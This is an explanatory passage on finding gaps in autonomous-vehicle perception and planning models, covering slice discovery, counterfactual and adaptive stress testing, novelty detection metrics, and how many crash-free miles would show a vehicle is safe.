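A model may fail to learn something even when the training data contains enough examples of it. Hodge and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of gap. An audit of the data cannot find it, so slice discovery looks for it in the model's errors. A slice is a group of similar inputs, such as cones in front of a brick wall. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount, and whose members are as alike as possible so that people can interpret it. The search must use images that the model did not train on, because a deep network often fits its training images almost perfectly, leaving few errors to group.

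*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a procedure in five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled test images and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Use a vision-language model to turn each image into an embedding.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class, so that what remains describes the surroundings more than the object.
4. Reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions and group the images that lie close together.
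5. Put several images from each group into a collage and ask a vision-language model to describe it in five words.

Suppose the cart's developers test it on 20,000 images and find 40 errors, an error rate of 0.2%. The procedure divides the images into 100 groups of 200. One group, which the vision-language model describes with words like "brick" and "shadow", contains 30 of the 40 errors. The cart is wrong on 15% of the images in this group, 75 times its overall error rate.

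Smaller differences may be due to chance. If the 40 errors fell at random, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the 100 groups contained three or more, even though three errors in 200 images is more than seven times the average rate. Developers should therefore take and test new pictures of any suspicious condition before drawing conclusions. The original test of 2,000 images, with four errors, would have too few errors to group usefully.

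Object detectors need a different version of slice discovery, because they can miss an object or report one that isn't there. *VISLIX* (2025) groups both kinds of error, using embeddings that include the area around each bounding box. It then adds correct detections with similar embeddings to each group and calculates what share of the objects there the detector found and what share of its reports were correct. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), existing benchmarks for slice discovery mostly test whole-image classification with simplified false correlations, so success on them is weak evidence that a method would work on crowded street scenes.

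Slice discovery finds nothing where there are no labelled images, so it would not reveal how the cart handles people. It would also miss the problem in the second yard, where the label "cone" is correct, so the images don't count as errors.

### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual test compares two scenes that differ in a single respect. Fail2Drive is built from such pairs, and success rates fell by about a fifth when one thing changed. In one scenario, Gerstenecker and colleagues add a pedestrian who crosses the road while the vehicle is passing a construction site. The training data includes construction sites and pedestrians, but no examples in which the vehicle has to stop halfway through overtaking.

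Developers can look for gaps by changing a scene in a way that shouldn't affect the machine's behaviour, then checking whether it does. For example, a cart that brakes for a person in a grey coat should also brake for the same person in an orange vest. Developers don't need a correct answer for either scene, since a difference in behaviour is enough to show that something is wrong. They can also test changes that should affect behaviour, such as replacing a cone with a person. A cart needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that brakes for everything would pass the first and one that swerves at the slightest change might pass the second.

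Comparing the routes pair by pair also gives more information than comparing the two averages. Suppose a vehicle drives 100 pairs of routes and succeeds on 85 of the original routes and 63 of the changed ones. It may have failed 25 changed routes whose originals it solved, and solved three whose originals it failed. Those three are probably due to chance, such as the timing of other traffic, and they suggest that chance explains only a few of the 25 failures. If the counts were 34 and 12 instead of 25 and three, the averages would be the same, but chance would explain many more of the failures, and the developers would need to repeat each route several times before blaming the change.

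Counterfactual tests are good at revealing shortcuts. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site, PlanT 2.0 no longer reacted to the site. But someone has to choose what to change, and a team that believes the cart relies on shape may never try a different colour.

### Letting a program search for the crash

A program can choose thousands of scenes to run in a simulator, but choosing them at random is inefficient when the vehicle rarely fails. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find failures faster. It trains a separate search program, rewarding it for causing likely failures, and leaves the vehicle's software unchanged.

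Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. Three of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, a company that develops such trucks. The test scene was a car cutting in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the search program could alter only where the truck believed the car to be. It worked as follows:

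1. At each moment, the search program chooses an error in the car's position.
2. The simulator adds the error to the true position and passes the result to the truck's planner, which drives accordingly.
3. The search program receives a reward of log p for the error, where p is how likely a sensor is to make it. Implausible errors therefore cost more.
4. If the run ends without a crash, the program loses α + c × d points, where d is the shortest distance between the two vehicles during the run. A crash costs nothing.
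5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the search program to increase its total reward, and the next run begins.

The researchers set α to 5,000 and c to 1,000. A run in which the truck comes within 2 metres of the car therefore gets a penalty of 7,000 points, and one in which it comes within 1 metre gets a penalty of 6,000. The program can use the smaller penalty to detect that it is getting closer to a crash before it has caused one.

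The team compared AST with random errors and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on the error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, uses it to produce new patterns, then repeats both steps. Each search method had 1,000 training runs before the test below.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
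| AST | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% is how often a program that controls the position errors can force a crash after training, not the truck's failure rate. AST mostly found variations of one pattern, and its errors were much less likely than those DiFS found, which were about as likely as random ones. The few collisions DiFS found are therefore probably more useful to engineers. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of its nine collisions, and blamed the planner for the other five.

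Random errors made a simple academic driving model crash in 40.1% of runs but caused no crashes with the commercial planner. Results from simple models are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find failures in commercial software.

The researchers also looked for what the AST collisions had in common. They reduced 300 of the error patterns to a few typical ones, which an engineer can act on more easily than 300 separate crashes. These typical patterns caused collisions again when the simulator replayed them. The errors just before impact mattered most, and errors along the road mattered more than errors across it.

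A search covers only what the program is allowed to vary. In this experiment, the program varied the perceived position of one car, so it could not discover that the truck fails to recognise an overturned trailer. If the cart's search program can only move cones and dim the lights, it will never add a person to the scene.

The search also needs a sensible definition of failure. If a program controls another driver, the easiest way to cause a collision may be to ram the vehicle being tested from behind, from which testers learn nothing about the vehicle's software. *Dynasto* (2026) argues that testers need diverse failures that involve plausible behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to control other road users and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best, to choose the starting conditions.

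### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Engineers usually build simulators by hand, so the simulators contain only objects that someone modelled. A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will show next from what they show now and how the vehicle moves. A tester can start from a real recording, have the world model generate a child running into the road, and see how the driving model responds. This lets the tester try a dangerous situation without modelling the child by hand or endangering a real one.

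Flaws in the generated scene can make the test results misleading. If the child slides along without moving its legs, a vehicle might fail to brake for reasons that would never arise on a road. It might also brake because of a visual flaw that real scenes lack. Even a developer's most convincing video clips cannot rule out either problem, since a scene can look right to a person and still affect a driving model differently from a real one.

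A better check is to use the world model to recreate drives that the developers have already recorded, run the driving model on both versions, and compare what it does. Someone other than the world model's developer should choose the drives. If the driving model brakes in the real recording but not in the copy, its behaviour in newly invented scenes proves little. Even a perfect match leaves some doubt about invented scenes, because there are no real recordings of them to compare with.

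World models can also have the same gaps as the models they test. If the cart's developers train a world model only on their own 10,000 images, it has no examples of how a person looks or walks. Training it on a wide range of other videos would probably provide those examples, but someone would still have to request scenes with people in them.

### Searching recordings and driving in the shadow

All the methods so far depend to some extent on what developers think of. Recordings of ordinary driving can contain things they never considered, but these are hard to find in thousands of hours of video, so log mining uses software to search for them. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) applies a vision-language model to driving recordings and gives two examples of what it found. One is a person in a wheelchair in the traffic lane, whom standard detectors often mistake for a pedestrian or cyclist. The other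 is a large dumpster blocking the way, the kind of object that many systems filter out as background. These examples were selected, so they don't show how many unusual scenes the search missed.

Shadow mode compares the model with a human driver. The model receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but a person controls the vehicle. The software saves the moments when the model's plan differs from the driver's actions, and engineers review them. Developers can also make the same comparison using recordings. Uber could have used either method on the route in Tempe where its test vehicles regularly met jaywalkers.

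An operator drives the cart around the yard while the model runs without controlling it. When someone steps out, the operator brakes, but the model plans to steer around the person as if they were a cone. The software saves the scene because the two responses differ, even though nobody had thought of people as a case to check. It also saves a scene in the second yard, where the operator stops at a cone and the model plans to pass it.

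Most disagreements between the model and the operator are harmless, and are probably small differences in speed. A model that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1% of them differ noticeably from the operator's, engineers have 360 disagreements an hour to review. They can rank these by how close the model's planned path comes to an obstacle, but if the model failed to detect the obstacle, a laser scanner or a second detector would have to supply its position.

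Shadow mode also misses faults that appear only when the model is in control. The human keeps the vehicle on course, so the model never has to recover from its own drift. A model that relies on the dashboard's brake light would look competent in shadow mode, as it would on recordings.

Shadow driving also misses mistakes that the driver and the model share, because their choices don't differ. If the human had been driving one of the five other vehicles that passed the stopped school bus in Austin, the comparison would not have flagged a model that planned to pass it too. The drives must also include the event being tested. If someone steps in front of the cart once every 50 hours on average, there is still about a 14% chance that it never happens in 100 hours of shadow driving.

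### Which method would have caught which fault

The table shows the methods applied to four of the cart's faults. The last column is for a cart that recognises people but has no penalty in its planner for hitting them.

| Method | Labels a person "cone" or "clear" | Fails to recognise cones at dusk | Drives past a cone that means "stop" | Has no penalty for hitting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage audit | if "person" is on the list | yes, if "dusk" is on the list | if the list includes what a cone means at each site | no |
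| Held-out class | shows that unfamiliar objects get known labels | no | no | no |
| Slice discovery | no, without labelled images of people | if the test images include dusk | no, because the label is correct | no |
| Counterfactual test | if the tester swaps a cone for a person | if the tester changes the light | if the tester changes the rule for cones | if the tester adds a person |
| Search in simulation | if the simulator contains people | if the program can vary the light | if passing the cone counts as a failure | if the simulator contains people and hitting one counts as a failure |
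| Generated scenes | if someone asks for a person | if the dusk is realistic | if the tester specifies the rule | if someone asks for a person |
| Log mining and shadow mode | if a person appears during a drive | if the drives include dusk | in shadow mode, if the drives include the second yard | in shadow mode, if the operator brakes for a person |

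## Can a model be made to notice that an input is new?

Software that searches driving logs for strange scenes needs a way to recognize them. A novelty detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A good detector would stop the cart for people, wheelbarrows and anything else its developers forgot to include in the training data.

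### How a detector scores an input

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, where a low value suggests that the input is new. Softmax classifiers already compute it, but it often stays high on unfamiliar inputs.

The energy score takes account of how high the raw scores are overall, which softmax ignores. For raw scores z₁ to z_K it is

E = −ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)),

and a higher energy suggests a newer input. Raw scores of 12 and 2 give the same confidence as −40 and −50, but their energies are −12 and 40. If the training images have energies around −12, the second input stands out.

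Distance scores use the network's features instead of its raw scores. One common method, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, include in their tests, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of the training images. It then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

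Here h is the input's features, μ is the average features of the class, and Σ is the covariance, which measures how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each feature's difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular shape for the distribution of features. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new input's features to one of the closest stored examples. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a version that uses the fifth closest.

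The cart's two features were the amount of orange and the amount of upright edge. Suppose that in pictures of cones, each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the raw score is half the gap for "cone" and minus half the gap for "clear". The table compares a new picture of a cone (orange 0.95, edge 1.1) with a picture of the worker in the orange vest (orange 0.8, edge 1.4).

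| Score | Cone | Worker | Which looks newer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.995 | 0.998 | the cone |
| Energy | −2.63 | −3.00 | the cone |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 | 4.5 | the worker |

The worker's distance is √[(−0.2/0.1)² + (0.4/0.1)²] = √20, or about 4.5. If the features follow a bell curve, a distance threshold of 3.03 would stop the cart for the worker and for only 1% of cones. The energy score fails here because the worker's extra height raises the score for "cone", which lowers the energy.

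The distance score depends just as much on what the features measure. A crouching worker with features of 0.95 and 1.1 would get the same distance as the cone.

Other detectors need examples of new things. Outlier exposure and the "none of these" class, which did well in the tests on small images, both work this way. Developers have to choose the examples, and their choice affects what the detector finds.

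### Why a density model can prefer the wrong images

A density model learns how likely each possible image is under the training distribution. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether new images can be detected by their low likelihood under such a model, and found that this method can fail completely.

One experiment trained a density model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested it on pictures of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The experiment measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

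| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

The model gave the house numbers a much higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of density model. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

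Glow transforms an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) that should follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|,

where the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first term, as they should, but much higher on the second. That made the second term the obvious suspect. However, when the researchers built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, the house numbers still came out ahead.

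Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result for this simpler version by the averages and variances of the two collections and the curvature of the model's density. The house-number images have roughly the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to that average, where the density is high.

A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 shows how data that vary less can receive a higher likelihood. If data have mean 0 and variance v, their average log-likelihood under this curve is −½ ln(2π) − v/2. Data with a variance of 0.25 therefore score 0.375 nats (0.54 bits) higher on average than data with a variance of 1, even though the curve has the same mean and variance as the second set. This difference applies to a single dimension and would add up across the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

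High density is also a poor sign of familiarity when there are this many dimensions. With 3,072 independent bell curves, density is highest at the exact centre, but almost no samples fall near it. A typical sample lies about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations away. Similarly, a plain grey image can have a very high density even if the training data contain nothing like it. Such a model might assign a higher density to a camera view filled with uniform smoke than to an ordinary street.

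Developers can set the detector to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This would catch most of the house numbers, but it would miss any new kind of image whose likelihood fell in the normal range.

### Measuring a detector, and the problem of rare events

Two numbers appear in most tests of novelty detectors. The first is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The formula in Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, amounts to picking one familiar and one new input at random:

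AUROC = P(the new input scores higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal).

If four familiar inputs have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two new inputs have scores of 4 and 7, there are eight ways to pair a new input with a familiar one. The new input scores higher in seven of these pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that familiar inputs tend to score higher than new ones.

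The second number is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Testers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the new inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs that also raise an alarm. In the small example, catching both new inputs requires a threshold of 4 or less. The familiar input with a score of 6 then raises a false alarm, so the rate is 25%. Some researchers instead report the share of new inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

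Neither number depends on how rare new inputs are, but that rarity matters a great deal in use. Suppose the cart's detector catches 95% of new images and raises a false alarm on only 1% of familiar ones, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. The cart takes ten images a second, so when nearly all of them are familiar, it would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

If someone steps in front of the cart once every 50 hours and stays in view for two seconds, then 20 of the 1.8 million images from those 50 hours show a person. The detector raises an alarm for 19 of those 20 images and for about 18,000 of the rest, so only about one alarm in 950 is for an image that shows a person.

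Developers could require three alarms in a row before the cart stops, but false alarms tend to repeat because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A puddle that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next nine as well. The rule would therefore leave more false alarms than the total of about two in 50 hours expected if they were independent.

### Finding unknown objects on roads

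Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the best-known tests for unexpected objects in street scenes. Both require a system to give every pixel a novelty score. The system therefore cannot skip an object entirely, but a planner usually needs separate objects with positions and sizes. OoDIS, a newer benchmark, uses Fishyscapes together with RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly, the test sets of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and also tests whether a detector can draw a box around each unknown object.

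Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors for this task with artificial examples of unknown objects:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street. The final list has 90 kinds, including household items and animals.
2. An image generator paints one of these objects into a real street photograph, either in place of an ordinary object or on a free stretch of road.
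3. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever the user names in words, checks the result. It corrects the box if the object is there, and the software discards the box if the generator painted nothing. If the generator has merely replaced one car with another, the software restores the original picture.
4. The researchers train an ordinary detector on these pictures, with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

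Image generators don't always produce what was requested, so without the third step the detector would learn to treat some ordinary cars as unknown objects.

The table gives average precision out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and ranks them above its false detections. Each score is an average over ten thresholds for how closely a box must fit an object.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
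|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of pixels with high uncertainty | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Open-vocabulary detector, no extra training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Artificial outliers, DINO-DETR (small) | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| Artificial outliers, DINO-DETR (large) | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Artificial outliers, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO do surprisingly well here without specific training on unknown objects. But someone has to name the class to look for, and nobody knows in advance what the unknown object will be. Even the general name for the extra class affected the results. When Ilyas and colleagues called it "anomaly" instead of "OOD", the precision of their trained version of Grounding DINO rose from 21.4 to 26.9 on the RoadAnomaly dataset but fell from 27.4 to 25.7 on the LostAndFound dataset.

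RoadAnomaly is hard partly because its pictures come from the web rather than a vehicle's camera. Some show dense groups such as a flock of sheep, while the training pictures had at most three artificial outliers each.

Precision scores don't show how many objects a vehicle would miss. In a separate comparison, the small DINO-DETR trained on artificial outliers found 474 of the 557 unknown objects in RoadObstacle, with 471 false detections, and 1,245 of the 1,928 in LostAndFound, with 2,565 false detections. Before that training, the same kind of detector had found only 142 objects in RoadObstacle and 553 in LostAndFound. An older method called VOS found 16 and 334. VOS learns to flag boxes that contain something unfamiliar, but it can only flag boxes that the detector has already drawn.

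This is real progress, and accuracy on ordinary objects fell by at most about two points. But roughly half of the detections on RoadObstacle were false, even though the pictures were chosen because they contain obstacles. The share of false detections would be much higher on an ordinary drive, where such obstacles are rare.

### A familiar image can still go wrong

Guérin and colleagues argue that a vehicle should detect when its model is wrong, rather than when an input is new. A model can be wrong about a familiar input or right about a new one.

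They illustrate the difference by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier correctly labeled 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. Nobody can say at which point the images become new. A detector that rejected every image at twice the brightness would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

The researchers then asked how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They simulated one by marking the test images they knew were new. They did this for 27 combinations of familiar and new images and two networks. When the new images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the new images were altered versions of familiar ones.

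They also compared six real detectors. The one that caught the most errors was not the one that caught the most new inputs, so ranking detectors by how well they catch new inputs can lead developers to choose the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) accepts this argument and counts a detector as good if it rejects the model's wrong answers and keeps the correct ones, whether or not the inputs are new.

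Zimmermann and colleagues used the same principle to build a system that predicts when an object detector has missed a person. It compares two summaries of each photograph, one from the detector's own features and one from DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabeled images. A small network learns to make the two summaries similar when the detector has found everyone and different when it has missed someone. If they differ too much, the system rejects the photograph.

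The table shows the percentage of people the detector found in the photographs each method accepted. The researchers set every threshold so that 5% of ordinary photographs raised a false alarm. The unfamiliar styles were cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Method of rejecting photographs | Ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar styles (average) | Bad weather only |
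|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 29.1 | 66.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 32.8 | 68.3 |
| ViM (another feature-based detector) | 65.5 | 32.4 | 67.3 |
| Failure prediction | 84.5 | 34.2 | 71.4 |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty detectors were almost useless for telling safe images from unsafe ones. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while failure prediction had 0.93. This supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues, because the person detector was missing people in photographs that were not new.

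The figure rose from 64.3% to 84.5% because the system rejected photographs in which people were hard to find, not because the detector found more people. The test also used general photographs instead of road scenes. Running a second large model takes time that a moving vehicle may not have.

In the unfamiliar styles, failure prediction's advantage over a nearest-neighbour detector shrank to 1.4 percentage points. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results table gives the 34.2% shown here.) A likely reason is that failure prediction learns from labelled mistakes, and the training photographs provided no examples of mistakes on tattoos or cartoons. The cart's developers would have the same problem, because they could collect examples of the model confusing cones with clear road but none of it mistaking a person for a cone.

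Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. The cart gets 0.2% of familiar images wrong, which is about 3,600 of the 1.8 million in the earlier example. A perfect novelty detector would flag none of those, only the 20 images of the person, so it would catch 0.6% of all the errors. It would score very poorly by the standard of Guérin and colleagues, even though the 20 errors it caught are the ones that could kill someone.

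The two standards agree on a new kind of object, because a closed-set classifier has no correct label to give it. Guérin and colleagues recommend including new objects in tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do.

### What familiar examples cannot teach

Most novelty detectors learn only from familiar examples. Theorists have asked whether this can ever be enough, and the answer depends on how familiar and new inputs relate to each other.

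Familiar and new inputs sometimes overlap. At a great distance, a cone and a child in an orange coat may produce the same few orange pixels. Whether an alarm is the better response depends on how often each occurs, and the cart's training data can't show this because they contain no children. Fang and colleagues proved that if overlap is possible, no learning method can get close to the best available detector in every case, however many familiar examples it has.

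They also proved that detection can remain unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed that restriction and showed that the problem remains even with no limit on the number of training examples. Any finite set of cone pictures leaves gaps between them, and a gap might contain cones that nobody photographed, or people. The training pictures are identical in both cases, so a detector cannot learn from them which is true.

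Learning becomes possible if developers can assume more, for example that every new input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if it would be familiar in every situation consistent with the training examples. Under the distance assumption, this rule accepts anything within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts a new input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as examples accumulate.

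If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, but the number may be too large to collect. A region ten times as wide as τ contains 100 cells of width τ when there are two features, and 10²⁰ when there are twenty. Real images probably occupy only a small part of that space, which would reduce the number of examples needed.

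Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. House numbers differ from animals in both ways, but a person in the cart's yard differs from a cone only in content, so neither argument gives the developers much reason to trust a detector there. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

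### The result depends on the outliers in the test

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows how much a small change in the test can affect the results. Its experiments included likelihood-ratio detectors, which are meant to avoid the density paradox by comparing two density models, one trained on normal images and the other on altered copies. The detectors were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers at different brightness levels. The table shows their AUROC.

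| Altered copies used for the second model | 0.2× brightness | 0.6× | Normal | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with fine detail removed (SVD) | 0.296 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.749 |
| Blurred images | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |

Both detectors do well on pictures of house numbers at normal brightness, and a developer would probably choose the second. But when the same house numbers appear in very bright pictures, the second detector does worse than guessing, and the first fails when the pictures are very dark. A detector of a different type scored between 0.944 and 0.993 at every level of brightness, so not all detectors have this weakness.

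Training on sample outliers raises a similar worry, because the detector may only learn to find the kinds of object it was shown. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the 20 of their 90 kinds of artificial object that also appeared in the test sets. With Grounding DINO, the precision on LostAndFound fell from 29.2 to 25.6. Removing 20 kinds that appeared in no test set instead lowered it to 25.1. The loss therefore seems to come from less variety in training, rather than from not having seen the particular objects in the test.

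### Using a detector before deployment

Developers can use a detector to search logs even if it is too unreliable to control a vehicle, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, whereas on the road it may cause a sudden stop. They score every image, group neighbouring images into single events, and review the events with the highest scores. The cart's developers might review the top 200 events from 50 hours of driving instead of 18,000 false alarms. If one of those events shows a person, they have found the gap in their data before anyone gets hurt.

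*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge built around this task. Entrants build a system that searches normal driving data for hazards and accidents and writes a report on each. The challenge extends an earlier collection of more than 200 dashcam videos showing hazards that are usually missing from training data, such as kangaroos, plastic bags blowing across the road, and smoke. The earlier collection also records how the drivers reacted, so testers can compare what a system flags with what made a driver brake.

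Reviewers should also look at a random sample of low-scoring events. If they review only high-scoring events, they won't find the new inputs that the detector misses. For example, a worker whose features resemble those of a cone would get a low score.

Developers who want to use the detector in the vehicle as well need to test it on kinds of unfamiliar input they didn't use to build it. The cart's team could choose the features and the threshold using wheelbarrows and buckets, then test the finished detector on dummies, bicycles and smoke. If the detector misses the dummies and the team adjusts the threshold until it catches them, dummies no longer count as a test, and the team needs something else that is new. Zimmermann and colleagues followed this rule for their threshold, which they set on ordinary photographs and left unchanged for all six unfamiliar styles.

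The team should also report results separately for each kind of novelty. A detector that catches every bucket and bicycle but only half of the dummies could still average above 80%. The test should also include familiar scenes whose appearance has changed, such as cones on wet ground, because a detector that raises an alarm whenever it rains will soon be switched off.

Hodge and colleagues suggest that novelty detection can also serve as an acceptance criterion for the software. The cart's developers could record a week of driving at a new site and refuse to deploy the model there if too many of the scenes score as new. They would then have good reason to collect more data. A low count would be weaker evidence in favor of deploying, because the detector may have the same blind spots as the model whose features it uses.

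## How much testing before deployment is enough?

Suppose the cart's developers have fixed every gap they could find, and the cart now stops for dummies, wheelbarrows and anything else they put in front of it. They still have to decide when to let it work without an operator. The most obvious evidence is a long run without an accident, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

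Let p be the chance that a vehicle fails in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The developers want to rule out any p so high that a clean record would have been a fluke. Taking 5% as the limit for a fluke, they solve

e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

If a vehicle drives n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works for other units, such as trials. If the cart stops for a dummy 3,000 times in a row, the developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials with that dummy in that yard.

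*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American traffic. The death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required test distance grows as human drivers become safer. The American rate was 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which makes the distance 273 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an early official estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles.

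These distances assume that the vehicles kill nobody. A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 273 million to 431 million miles. The test is also likely to reject good vehicles. One that is twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, so it would have a 22% chance of causing none.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x times the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human injury rate they used.

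### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same for all n miles. When developers change the software, the earlier miles are evidence only about the old version.

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, roughly 4 million miles a week, a single version of the software would need about 16 months to cover 273 million miles. If the company released a new version every month, each would cover about 17 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the American average.

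Miles driven with earlier versions still provide some evidence about a new one. A new rule for pulling over probably doesn't affect how a modular vehicle brakes for pedestrians, but retraining an end-to-end model could affect anything it does. When the warehouse robot was retrained to pass cartons, it stopped waiting when they blocked its way. Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by testing each new version on situations recorded with earlier ones, but nobody can say in general how many miles with an old version are equivalent to one mile with the new one.

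Waymo pools the miles from all its releases in its safety statistics. It argues that splitting them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It assesses the safety of a new release separately, using internal tests before the release. The pooled figures can show that the fleet has been safe on average, but not that the latest release is safe.

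### Estimating what nobody has seen

A clean record also says little about situations that have not come up yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how common they are in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Developers sort all the encounters in their logs into kinds and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is roughly

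(number of kinds seen once) / (number of encounters).

If we hide one of the N encounters at random, its kind will be missing from the other N − 1 only if that kind occurred once. If N₁ kinds occurred once, the chance of this is exactly N₁/N. The next encounter is in nearly the same position relative to the N before it, so the chance that its kind is new is about N₁/N.

If a log of a million encounters contains 200 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 200/1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. A vehicle that has one encounter per mile would then meet a new kind every 5,000 miles on average. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would at first meet about 800 new kinds a week.

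The estimate depends on how finely the developers sort encounters into kinds. They will soon have seen "person" many times, but if they treat "person carrying a mattress" as a separate kind, the log will contain many more kinds that occurred only once. The estimate also assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones, so it no longer holds when the fleet moves to a new city. It counts harmless new kinds along with dangerous ones, though developers can repeat the count for dangerous encounters only.

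### Why more driving may not help much

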